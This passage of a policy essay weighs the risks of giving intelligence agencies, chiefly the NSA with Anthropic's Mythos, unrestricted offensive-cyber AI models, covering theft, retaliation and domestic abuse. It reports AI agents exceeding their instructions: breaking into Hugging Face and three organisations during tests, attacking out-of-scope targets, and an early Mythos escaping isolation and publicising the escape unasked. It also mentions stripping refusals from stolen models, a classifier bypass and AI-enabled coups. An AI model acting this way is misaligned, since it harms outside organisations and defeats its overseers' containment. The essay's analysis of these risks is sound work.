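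It is debatable how much of this the NSA caused. Microsoft's fix was two months old when WannaCry struck, and the ICO says the affected health organisations had the same weaknesses and could have taken simple steps to protect themselves. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepts that customers have to install updates. He puts the rest of the blame on governments that stockpile flaws, and compares the theft to someone stealing the US military's Tomahawk missiles. If the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, most machines would probably have had the fix by 2017. Some would not, since millions of systems were still vulnerable in late 2018, well over a year after WannaCry made the danger obvious.

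A stolen AI model would be harder to use than a stolen exploit, and also harder to counter. An exploit is a small file that runs on an ordinary computer, while the files of a leading model are very large and need expensive hardware, so fewer thieves could use them. But a software maker can defeat an exploit with one fix, whereas a stolen model could go on to find other flaws. The developer also could not effectively withdraw a stolen model, because people can copy and redistribute it, as Goemans and colleagues note of openly published models.

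Refusals give little protection once someone has stolen the model's files, because the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing. If the thief has stolen only a login, the developer can close the account.

Smith also mentions that flaws stockpiled by the CIA had appeared on WikiLeaks earlier in 2017. Two leaks from two agencies within months show that theft is not a remote possibility, but they do not give a reliable rate, because the public mostly hears of a theft when the thief publishes or uses what was stolen. A Chinese hacking group, Buckeye, reportedly used EternalBlue from March 2016, a year before the NSA warned Microsoft.

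Whether a state agency's access raises the risk of theft depends on where the model runs. An agency that uses the model on the developer's computers adds little risk, because the developer's copy exists anyway. A separate copy on a classified network gives thieves a second target, and intelligence agencies attract the most capable thieves.

### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how theft can outweigh misuse. One unit of harm is the harm that one successful hostile user causes.

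Suppose a developer releases a model to the public with safeguards. Ten users are hostile, and the safeguards let 10% of them succeed, so the expected harm is 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit. Now suppose the developer instead gives a version without safeguards to an entirely trustworthy agency, which causes no harm itself. There is a 2% chance that someone steals the model, and a theft would arm 100 hostile users, all of whom would succeed. The expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, twice that of the public release.

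The two options are equally risky when the theft chance multiplied by 100 equals 1, which gives 1%. More generally, if N is the number of hostile public users, f the share whom the safeguards fail to stop, and K the number of hostile users a theft would arm, the break-even theft chance is:

t* = (N × f) / K

Below t*, the agency version is safer. Each row of the table changes one assumption and holds the others fixed.

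| Changed assumption | Harm from public release | Harm from agency version | Break-even theft chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1% |
| Safeguards let 30% of hostile users succeed | 3 | 2 | 3% |
| Safeguards let 1% succeed | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1% |
| The public release has 100 hostile users | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| A theft arms 20 hostile users | 1 | 0.4 | 5% |
| A theft arms 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.1% |
| Defenders stop half of those whom a theft arms | 1 | 1 | 2% |
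| The agency's own operations add 0.5 units | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| Five agencies each hold a copy, each with a 2% theft chance | 1 | 9.6 | About 0.2% each |

Better public safeguards make the agency version compare less favorably, because they reduce the harm it would replace. A developer with excellent public safeguards therefore has less reason to make an unguarded copy for anyone. If the agency's own operations cause a full unit of harm, even perfect security cannot make its version safer than the public one. The last row assumes that thefts are independent and that a second theft causes no further harm, so it uses the chance that at least one of five copies is stolen, which is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

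The comparison assumes that the developer either releases the model to the public or gives it to an agency. It may do both, and the harms then add up to 3 units. If it withholds the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the harm from public release is zero, and an agency copy can only add to the total, however small the chance of theft. Being safer than the public is then a weak argument for giving an agency the model.

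The harm is also spread differently in the two cases, which averages don't show. If the ten public users succeed or fail independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds and a one in ten billion chance that all ten do. The agency version has a 98% chance of no harm and a 2% chance of 100 units at once. Frameworks that deal only with severe harm should give more weight to the agency pattern, even where the averages are equal. The contrast is weaker if one trick defeats the public safeguards for everybody, because all ten users would then succeed together.

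The EternalBlue case suggests that the assumption of 100 equally harmful thieves is too simple. Virus Bulletin names seven attacks or campaigns that used the leaked tools, including the BadRabbit ransomware and several schemes that hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. Most of the known damage came from WannaCry and NotPetya. The number of people who gain a capability through theft may matter less than whether one of them can build something that spreads by itself.

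### Models that exceed their instructions

A model's tendency to go beyond its instructions does not depend on who is using it. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to the investigation METR published in August. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

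The UK AI Security Institute has since tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

The institute's runs were simulations, and different scenarios could have produced quite different rates. The results are still worrying because the more capable model overstepped more often, and an agency running offensive operations might ask for a model without filters. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are stronger evidence because they happened to real organisations. Both developers failed to contain their own models despite knowing them better than any customer could.

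A closed network lowers the chance that a misbehaving model reaches outsiders, at least while the agency uses it to study software. An agency that wants to break into foreign systems must eventually connect the model, or the tools it writes, to those systems. After that, the agency is probably in a worse position than the developer, since the developer's staff largely cannot watch what happens.

The risk also becomes more severe. When a company's test agent breaks into a business, the company can apologise and explain. A government that finds an American agency's software in its military network or power grid controls has little reason to believe the software acted on its own.

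### Rivals who copy or retaliate

Every use of a hacking tool gives the target a chance to find and study it. When a state agency uses an AI model to develop an attack, the target sees the attack but not the model, so a rival could copy the technique but not the model's ability to invent more. If the model is released publicly, a rival's staff can open accounts under false names and use it directly. Considering only the risk of copying, a state agency holding the model is probably safer than a public release.

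Retaliation is a greater risk when the attacker is a state agency. A government seldom holds another country responsible for every criminal who lives there, but it may well retaliate against an attack by that country's intelligence service. Rival governments that learn an agency has an unrestricted model also have a reason to demand one from their own developers.

*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that abilities like Mythos's will reach competitors and eventually openly available models, as earlier advances did. The post gives no date, but if it is right, an agency's early access affects when rivals get such models more than whether they get them. Stealing a model would also do less harm over time, because a thief gains little once an equivalent is free to download.

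### Abuse at home

A government can arrest, prosecute or deport people on the basis of messages it steals, which a hostile member of the public cannot do. Abuse against the state's own population is therefore the risk that is most clearly worse when a state holds the capability than when the public does. An agency that can break into a foreign minister's phone could also break into the phone of an opposition leader or a journalist. Until now, the number of analysts has limited how many people an agency could watch closely, and a model that does the analysts' work removes much of that limit.

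The probability that an agency will use the capability to spy on citizens varies widely between customers. NATO staff who defend the alliance's networks have little occasion to do so, while a domestic security service has plenty. Safety frameworks give this risk little weight because a government can read its critics' messages for ten years without causing deaths or financial losses. A developer can limit such abuse only through the contract or the model's remaining refusals.

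### How the US government decides about software flaws

The US government already makes a similar judgement about individual software flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an agency that finds a zero-day submits it to a board drawn from several departments. The board decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for intelligence or military use. "Equities" are the interests that different parts of the government have in the outcome.

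The White House published the rules on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reports that they reveal which agencies take part in a secretive process and what those agencies must consider. Sauter's *Document* (2017) reproduces the accompanying White House statement, which lists the interests the board weighs: the defence of computer systems, the needs of intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, the effects on business, and relations with other countries. The board must consider how widely people use the product and how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw. It starts from a presumption of disclosure and each year reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. However, agreements with outside partners can restrict disclosure, so the presumption may not apply to a flaw bought from a private seller.

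Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the process works, because the flaws the board keeps are secret. FCW quotes a remark that the government has "given up some really exquisite capabilities" through disclosure. The remark may well be true, but it comes from the side with an interest in making it.

Under this process, the government assumes that someone else may find or steal a flaw even when an American agency holds it, and weighs that danger against what the agency would learn. Of the five routes, the board considers theft and independent discovery for each flaw, which is more than most safety frameworks require of a developer that supplies an agency.

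A board that considers flaws one by one could struggle to keep up with an AI model that finds hundreds of them. If agencies in several countries have similar models, a flaw that one agency finds is more likely to be found elsewhere, which strengthens the case for disclosure. The rules also apply only to flaws, so an agency could submit everything its model finds and still keep a model that can find more. No comparable public process reviews the model itself. A developer could at least require, as a condition of access, that flaws found with its model go through the board.

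### Arguments for judging by the holder

Governments most readily point to legal accountability. An agency answers to courts, legislators and inspectors, whereas a developer may never learn the real name of a criminal with an account. But courts and legislators can correct only what they know about. The NSA collected the telephone records of millions of Americans in bulk for years, with the approval of a court that sat in secret. The public learned of it through a leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. Congress then ended bulk collection, but this correction came late and depended on the leak. Accountability is a better reason to trust an agency when the developer's cleared staff, or an inspector with technical help, can see how the agency uses the model.

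An expert agency gains less from a model than a less skilled user would, which is a reason to worry less about some deliberate misuse, but not about theft. A criminal who steals the agency's copy gets everything the model offers, regardless of the agency's skill. The copy may even be more dangerous if the agency's staff have improved it for attacks.

A country that can strike back may deter some attacks, because states fear retaliation, and a country with no offensive capability invites pressure. But deterrence requires rivals to know roughly what they face, and agencies keep cyber capabilities secret because disclosure spoils them. WannaCry, which Washington blamed on North Korea, and NotPetya both used an American tool and struck American companies at a time when the United States had one of the strongest offensive programmes in the world. Defenders of deterrence can fairly reply that prevented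 attacks leave no trace, but for the same reason nobody can show how much an additional AI model would add.

The argument that these capabilities help agencies defend citizens is harder to answer. Agencies use what they learn to stop attacks and protect troops, and if developers refuse to help, hostile states whose own developers cooperate gain an advantage. A sum of expected harms leaves out these benefits. Goemans and colleagues accept that how much risk to tolerate also depends on the benefits. An agency could say that the intelligence it gained from EternalBlue was worth the risk of keeping the exploit, and outsiders could not disprove that claim.

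The best reply is to ask what the agency could do without safeguards that it could not do with them. An agency can protect citizens by finding and repairing flaws in the country's own systems, without attacking a foreign network. If it does need to attack, the developer would have to weigh a danger that falls partly on the public against a secret benefit, and would largely have to take the agency's word for that benefit.

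### Arguments against judging by the holder

Leaks are the best-supported objection because of EternalBlue. The reply is that the developer's copy is also a target, and a company's security may be weaker than an agency's. The relevant risk is therefore the amount that the extra copy adds. To use invented numbers again, if the developer's copy has a 5% chance of being stolen, a second copy with an independent 2% chance raises the overall probability to 6.9%. An agency can avoid most of the increase by using the model on computers that the developer guards, but the developer's systems would then handle its secret requests. The agencies with the most sensitive work, whose copies would attract the most skilled thieves, are the least likely to agree to this.

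Critics also fear escalation. Breaking into a network to spy looks much the same at first as breaking in to prepare sabotage, so the target may assume sabotage. AI agents could also carry out many such intrusions at once during a crisis. But states have spied on each other's networks for decades without going to war over it. A capable model might also let an agency limit an operation to its target, which the Russian military failed to do with NotPetya. That advantage depends on the model staying within its instructions, and the evidence from 2026 on that point is poor.

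Concentrated power is a concern even if an agency never attacks anyone abroad. A small group trying to seize a country normally needs many soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities as one of the things that could let such a group do without that cooperation. An intelligence agency with the only unrestricted model would have such access.

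The Effective Altruism Forum post raises a different danger, that fewer people will be needed for targeted political disruption as abilities like those of Mythos spread. Wide release would increase that danger, so worries about coups are not by themselves a reason to give the model to everybody instead of an agency. A better response to those worries is to give it to several institutions that can check one another, such as the agencies that defend government networks and those that attack foreign ones. A developer could also remove refusals for work on foreign targets and keep them for domestic ones, but the model would often have difficulty telling the two apart because foreign and domestic organisations use the same software and cloud providers.

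Governments also change, and the officials who sign an agreement may be gone in a few years, leaving the model to their successors. The NSA kept EternalBlue for longer than a presidential term. Laws and career staff can provide some continuity, and a contract can let the developer withdraw. But a new government can change laws and dismiss staff, and withdrawal has little effect if the developer cannot reach the copy or has no final say over its use. The ageing of models is a better protection because it does not depend on anyone's cooperation. A model that is exceptional today may be ordinary by the time another government takes office, though this offers little protection if the developer has kept supplying newer ones.

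## Offensive cyber: Anthropic, Mythos and the National Security Agency

The NSA's use of Claude Mythos Preview is a practical test of the arguments about who holds dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it could be used to attack other people's computers. The NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign computers, was among the first to have it. Most of the evidence about how the agency uses the model comes from unnamed people, so the source of each claim matters as much as what happened.

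### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic published its findings about the model on 7 April 2026. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) highlights an attack on a complex target running Linux, the operating system of most of the world's servers. The model built the whole attack in under a day for less than $2,000. A small criminal group could afford that, and a state agency could afford hundreds of such attacks.

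In the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level tasks and was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to Paganini. The simulated attack is the more relevant result for an intelligence agency, because stealing a company's data usually means getting in through one machine, moving to others and carrying the data out, and a failure at any point can end the attempt. The simulation is weaker evidence about well-defended targets, where staff may notice the intruder. These are still the best figures from outside Anthropic because the institute sells no models, though British intelligence got its access to Mythos through the institute.

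Some specialists thought the alarm was excessive. In May, Reuters quoted a researcher with early access who said that AI that could hunt for flaws had existed for "months if not years". Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that in June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. OpenAI had also announced models with similar abilities by then, so Mythos Preview may have been exceptional in April but less so by June.

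### Project Glasswing

Anthropic argued that without restrictions, too many people would misuse the model before defenders could prepare. It expected comparable tools to be widely available within six to 24 months. Project Glasswing let the owners of important software use the model to find and fix flaws in their code before attackers could get similar tools.

The White House influenced who got access to Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials rejected Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations already in the programme. They were worried about security and believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. On 2 June, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The new members included NATO,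 the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA.

Partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at Booz Allen, a large government contractor, used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm said would once have taken a larger team several months. The partners counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been repaired, so it is unclear whether the programme has made software safer.

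### The first reports of the agency's use

On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing the use of Mythos Preview across the federal government. The Defense Department was meanwhile trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" over the company's limits on military use. Three days later, Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of that department, already had the model. One of its two sources said that other parts of the department were using it too.

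Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos. Its article says the other organisations with access mainly used the model to search their own systems for flaws, but this is not evidence that the NSA's use was defensive. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* later reported that the agency began with its own systems and then started testing Microsoft's. Testing Microsoft's software could serve defence or offence, because both the American government and many of the governments the NSA spies on depend on it.

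The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, did not have the model when Axios asked about it on 21 April, though Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos could do. The Trump administration had spent the previous year shrinking CISA, which may or may not explain the delay. The programme was meant to give defenders a head start, but it reached the National Security Agency, which also carries out cyberattacks, before it reached CISA, the main civilian agency devoted to defence.

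### Cyber Command's task force

In May, Politico reported that Cyber Command had set up a task force to speed the deployment of powerful AI models on the most secret military and NSA networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarises the report, which relied on three unnamed people. The task force would assess how to run models from OpenAI, Google and others safely on those networks. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, had announced it in an internal email two weeks earlier. A Cyber Command officer was to lead it, with technical help mainly from the NSA's AI Security Center.

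According to Politico, the immediate reason for the task force was the arrival of models like Mythos that find flaws faster than the best human hackers. But the task force was to prepare networks for several companies' models, and its existence does not show that any of those models had been used in an attack. Charles Moore, a retired general and former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that such tools were becoming essential for offensive and defensive operations.

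Officials who spoke on the record that spring confirmed their interest in the technology but said little about its use. Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, called Mythos "a watershed moment" at an event on 14 May, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*. Budget documents are firmer evidence of demand. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Cyber Command's request for AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027. The documents justify the money mostly on defensive grounds, such as spotting malicious activity and responding faster.

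### Anthropic's engineers inside the agency

The Financial Times published the first detailed account of preparation for attacks in early June. It reported that Anthropic had placed about six "forward-deployed" engineers, supplier staff who work alongside a customer, inside the NSA. Two people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the engineers were helping the agency customise the model for "specialized applications", and that the sources did not know whether the engineers assisted live operations.

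Other outlets repeated the report with differing degrees of confidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says in its headline that the model is already at work against China and Iran, while TechRepublic writes that the agency has begun exploring offensive uses. All of them rely on the one Financial Times article, so they don't corroborate it. Anthropic did not respond to TechCrunch's request for comment, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. The Financial Times is unlikely to have got the basic fact wrong, because one of its sources was a person close to Anthropic who defended the arrangement.

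"Customise" could mean that the engineers connect the model to the agency's own tools, write software that runs many copies of it against one target, or reduce its refusals.

The engineers could also replace some of the monitoring that a developer loses on a classified network, since they see some of what analysts ask the model to do while helping them use it. But six people cannot monitor all of a large agency's use, and secrecy rules would probably stop them from telling colleagues at Anthropic what they saw.

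### The White House limits of June

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models. Fable 5 was open to the public, while access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the protections, was still restricted. Fable 5 had classifiers, separate programs that check each request and pass dangerous ones to a weaker model. Three days later the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using either model. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports that Amazon had told the Commerce Department about a way around Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic said the method was narrow and that competitors' public models had similar weaknesses. The company had 90 minutes to comply and could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

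Some NSA analysts then learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to one of the two unnamed people who spoke to DiMolfetta. Although the rule was about foreigners, it also ended access for these American intelligence staff. The most likely explanation is that they used the model through a service Anthropic ran, which went down with the rest. If so, Anthropic could still withdraw the model from at least part of the agency.

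The other person said that the NSA might keep using earlier versions under existing arrangements. This fits Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*, which reports that Cisco and Dragos, two companies in Project Glasswing, kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost the access it had been promised. But a US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams (groups that attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses) no longer had Mythos at all, because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. Both accounts could be true if different parts of the agency had the model on different terms.

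The best evidence of any particular use of Mythos comes from the same weeks. On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that the model had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours, and named Rudd as his source. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said that Warner had misunderstood and that it was a red-team test of internal networks. On 23 June another official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems. Nobody outside the government can check how many systems the model got into or how fast, but a senator on the record and two unnamed officials agree that it was used in such a test.

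The test was defensive, but a team that has used a model to break into well-guarded American networks has practised much of what it would do to attack foreign ones.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after two and a half weeks, according to Johnson's (2026) blog post *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Mythos*. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, also reports that the government withdrew the ban. Neither says whether the NSA analysts got Mythos 5 back.

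### From August to December

In August, the New York Times article *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) went further than the earlier reports, citing current and former officials who said "critical tests" were under way to see whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. Hindustan Times' summary of the article, *US AI arms race*, adds that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally, and was testing American military networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

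The officials' word "tests" could cover three ways of finding a weakness in a foreign network. Analysts might study a copy of the network's software on their own machines, without touching the target. They might probe the network from outside, as criminals and researchers constantly do. Or they might break in, which would be an offensive operation whatever the agency called it.

These officials also had a reason to stress Mythos's promise. The Defense Department was trying to remove Anthropic's products, and senior NSA officials argued that losing Mythos would make it far harder for them to repair flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. A senior official who had recently left the government compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament". The officials' account is therefore better evidence that the agency values Mythos than of how well it performs against a defended foreign network.

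In October, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said at a conference that his command was using AI agents to run, defend "or attack the network", with a human checking all their work for now. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) does not identify which model the agents use. It may well be a competitor's, because of the department's dispute with Anthropic.

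The next official statement about Anthropic's models came on 20 November, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things that Anthropic refuses to do. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his answer, which does not clearly rule out using Mythos for foreign hacking. The question was about Claude in general, and in May Michael had called Mythos a "separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Foreign hacking is also not one of the two uses over which Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out.

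On 1 December unwire.hk reported that Anthropic had made a newer model, Mythos 5.2, available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for government and other regulated work. Public-sector cybersecurity teams can apply if they pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further conditions. Approved customers may use the model there on material covered by American arms-export rules. Anthropic presents this route as defensive, with staff who know each system checking the flaws and approving the repairs. Government defenders now have a public way to obtain the model, but the NSA's terms cannot be inferred from it.

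### Whether Mythos has taken part in a live operation

No official has confirmed that anyone used Mythos to break into a foreign network, and none of the unnamed sources claims to know of a specific case. Some of the claims are better supported than others.

| Claim | Who made it | How well supported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA has had access to Mythos | Several unnamed people, and a senator on the record | Very well, despite the agency's silence |
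| Mythos found flaws in classified US networks during authorised tests | The same senator, and two unnamed officials | Well, though the extent is disputed |
| About six Anthropic engineers helped the NSA customise it, partly with attacks in mind | Unnamed people in one newspaper | Fairly well, with no denial from Anthropic or the NSA |
| The NSA tested whether it could break into protected foreign networks | Unnamed current and former officials in another newspaper | Fairly well, but what "tests" covers is unclear |
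| The NSA used it in a live operation against a foreign target | Nobody with claimed knowledge | Unknown |

It would be a little surprising if the agency had not yet used anything Mythos found in an operation. It had the model for most of a year, employs people whose job is to exploit flaws, and had the developer's engineers available to help. But this is an inference from the agency's ordinary work, and the agency may have kept an unfamiliar model away from real targets because a mistake could expose its other tools.

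According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after contract talks had collapsed. The first reports that the American military used Claude in the war came in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. These reports show that an Anthropic model has supported a war, but not that anyone has used Mythos to break into a system.

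### Which version the agency holds

It is also unknown whether the NSA's copy refuses fewer requests than the one other Glasswing members use. Anthropic does not appear to have published a system card or risk assessment for a version of Mythos customised for an agency. The closest public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply-chain label and concerns Claude Gov, the version of its ordinary models that it supplied to national-security customers.

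*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once an agency had deployed it. The court still thought the company could influence the model, because Anthropic had trained it and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited times when the model had refused tasks the government requested, though Anthropic later resolved these problems.

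So the government version of Claude kept some refusals, and Anthropic was willing to deal with the ones that got in an agency's way. The court case and the events of June also suggest that Anthropic's control depends on how the model is deployed. Anthropic apparently had no way to access a deployed copy of Claude Gov, but NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 within days of a government order to the company. Anthropic would probably also be unable to access a copy of Mythos that an agency had moved onto its own network, which is the kind of deployment Cyber Command's task force was preparing for.

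### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had 25 pages of restrictions when its dispute with the Pentagon began and two by the end, according to the New York Times account in Hindustan Times. It would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "in a narrow set of cases" AI can undermine democratic values instead of defending them.

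Those cases never included foreign espionage. Anthropic's June 2024 terms for government customers allowed selected agencies to use Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. In his February 2026 statement on the dispute, Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work and listed cyber operations among agencies' existing uses of Claude. Supplying the NSA is therefore consistent with Anthropic's public statements from before Mythos existed.

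Anthropic's written rules are harder to apply to attacks. The 2024 terms kept a ban on "malicious cyber operations" but Anthropic did not define "malicious", so an agency acting under its country's laws could argue that the ban did not apply to it. On CNBC, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "weapons development". He may have been describing the company's general usage policy, which covers much more than the two points in dispute. If a weapons ban does apply to the NSA, Anthropic would have to decide whether an exploit built to disable a power station counts as a weapon. An exploit that only copies files is easier to defend as intelligence work.

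The person close to Anthropic who spoke to the Financial Times gave two reasons for helping the agency: that "the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack" and that adversaries will build attack agents anyway. The first is true of red teams, which have to attack a system to test it, but it is less convincing for foreign networks, because breaking into an Iranian ministry does not secure an American hospital's network. Espionage can warn of a planned attack, though, and this is how intelligence agencies usually justify it.

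Anthropic has published a good deal of evidence about adversaries. A report it released on 10 September describes Chinese operators, two of them undergraduates, who used its models to spy on about 50 organisations and stole data from some of them. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and searched for flaws with little direction. This account comes from *Anthropic's 154-Page Warning Is the Best Argument Yet for Beating China*, an opinion newsletter by amuse, who thinks the United States must win an AI race.

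The report supports Anthropic's fear of public release, since it shows what hostile users can do with less capable models that still have safeguards. It justifies attacks by the NSA less directly, because the most obvious responses to those users are to close their accounts, patch the software and detect intrusions sooner. An agency might also want to break into their networks to learn whom they plan to attack next, and Mythos could help with that.

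Amodei also objected that current models are not reliable enough to be trusted with autonomous weapons. The same worry applies to a model that attacks networks by itself. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of Mythos Preview was told to escape from an isolated computer and contact a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its escape on public websites without being asked (Johnson, citing the system card). Having a person approve each step, which Army Cyber Command says it requires, can reduce the risk of such behavior. Nobody has said whether the NSA requires this for Mythos or whether Anthropic asked for it.

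Critics suspect less principled motives. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to go public, and a grateful intelligence agency could help with both. These interests may have played a part, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. The company rejected the terms of a contract worth up to $200 million over its two refusals, so it was evidently willing to lose some government business.

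### The consistency charge

Paganini asks why a model too risky for a security researcher to download is acceptable at an intelligence agency when no one has confirmed any public disclosure, legal framework or congressional oversight.

The supply does not appear to breach Anthropic's safety framework, but this is a weak defence. The framework has no formal cyber threshold, so even a reckless sale of cyber capabilities could not breach it.

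The framework may still matter for biology and chemistry, where Anthropic's low risk rating for known weapons relied partly on its filters and access controls. Mythos Preview has biological knowledge even when a customer wants it for hacking. If engineers removed filters for the NSA, or the agency ran a copy on its own computers, Anthropic would need to check that the rating still held. It may have done so without publishing the result.

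A better defence comes from the threat model behind the restriction. Anthropic feared that criminals and hostile states would gain the ability to attack before defenders had repaired their software. Supplying the NSA does not give criminals that ability unless someone steals the model, and the agency could already break into foreign networks. On this reasoning, Anthropic could judge the model too dangerous for the public without judging it too dangerous for everyone, just as a company can refuse to sell explosives to the public and still sell them to an army.

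However, Project Glasswing was about repairing flaws as well as choosing who got Mythos, and the NSA wants some flaws to stay open so that it can use them in attacks. If Mythos finds a flaw in a widely used router, a Glasswing partner will report it, while the NSA may prefer to keep it secret. Because both have much the same model, the partners will find and close many of the flaws that the agency was saving, and the flaws that the agency keeps secret will stay open for longer. The conflict is smaller for software that is common in China or Iran but rare elsewhere, because Glasswing's members have little reason to examine it. It is greatest for products that are used everywhere, such as Microsoft's. Nobody has reported that Anthropic requires the agency to submit what Mythos finds to the government's board on software flaws.

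Paganini's complaint about oversight is partly out of date. He wrote on 6 June, and five days later Warner, a senior member of the committee that oversees the NSA, revealed that Rudd had told him about the tests on classified networks. It is not public whether the committee also knows about the offensive work. American intelligence agencies also operate under laws and executive orders, but these govern the agencies' conduct, not what a developer may supply.

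His complaint about disclosure is the strongest part of the charge. Anthropic told the public that it was limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive work, and it has never publicly amended that description to cover an agency preparing attacks. The NSA's offensive work may fall under a separate agreement, in which case the description of Glasswing would still be accurate, but the public would have no official account of that agreement. Anthropic could say, without naming targets, whether its engineers assist live operations, whether the agency's version refuses fewer requests, and who can withdraw it.

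## Offensive cyber: OpenAI's tiers of access and its Pentagon agreement

Anthropic limited Mythos to a short list of organisations because of the danger it posed. OpenAI offers the public models with comparable hacking skills and varies how much they refuse according to who is asking. In September 2026 OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations in the programme that lifts some of these refusals, compared with about 150 in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

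OpenAI's tiered access programme covers defensive work on systems that the customer has permission to test, while its separate agreement with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes" with a few exclusions. How far an agency may use OpenAI's models for attacks therefore depends partly on which arrangement it uses.

### Why OpenAI sorts its users

OpenAI calls its vetting scheme Trusted Access for Cyber. The company made the case for it in an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI expects advanced hacking abilities to spread whatever any one developer does, because techniques leak, competitors catch up and openly available models improve. Criminals can already do real harm with mid-range models. OpenAI therefore argues that limiting the best models to a few partners mostly holds back defenders, and that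 it is better to vet many defenders and adjust the controls. The more powerful or permissive the model, the stricter the vetting, monitoring and security requirements.

This argument is stronger the longer a developer's lead lasts, and Anthropic estimated that lead at six to 24 months. A short list gives the owners of important software a useful head start if the lead lasts two years, but if it lasts six months, the list helps them little and leaves out the water utilities and small hospitals that OpenAI wants to reach through security vendors.

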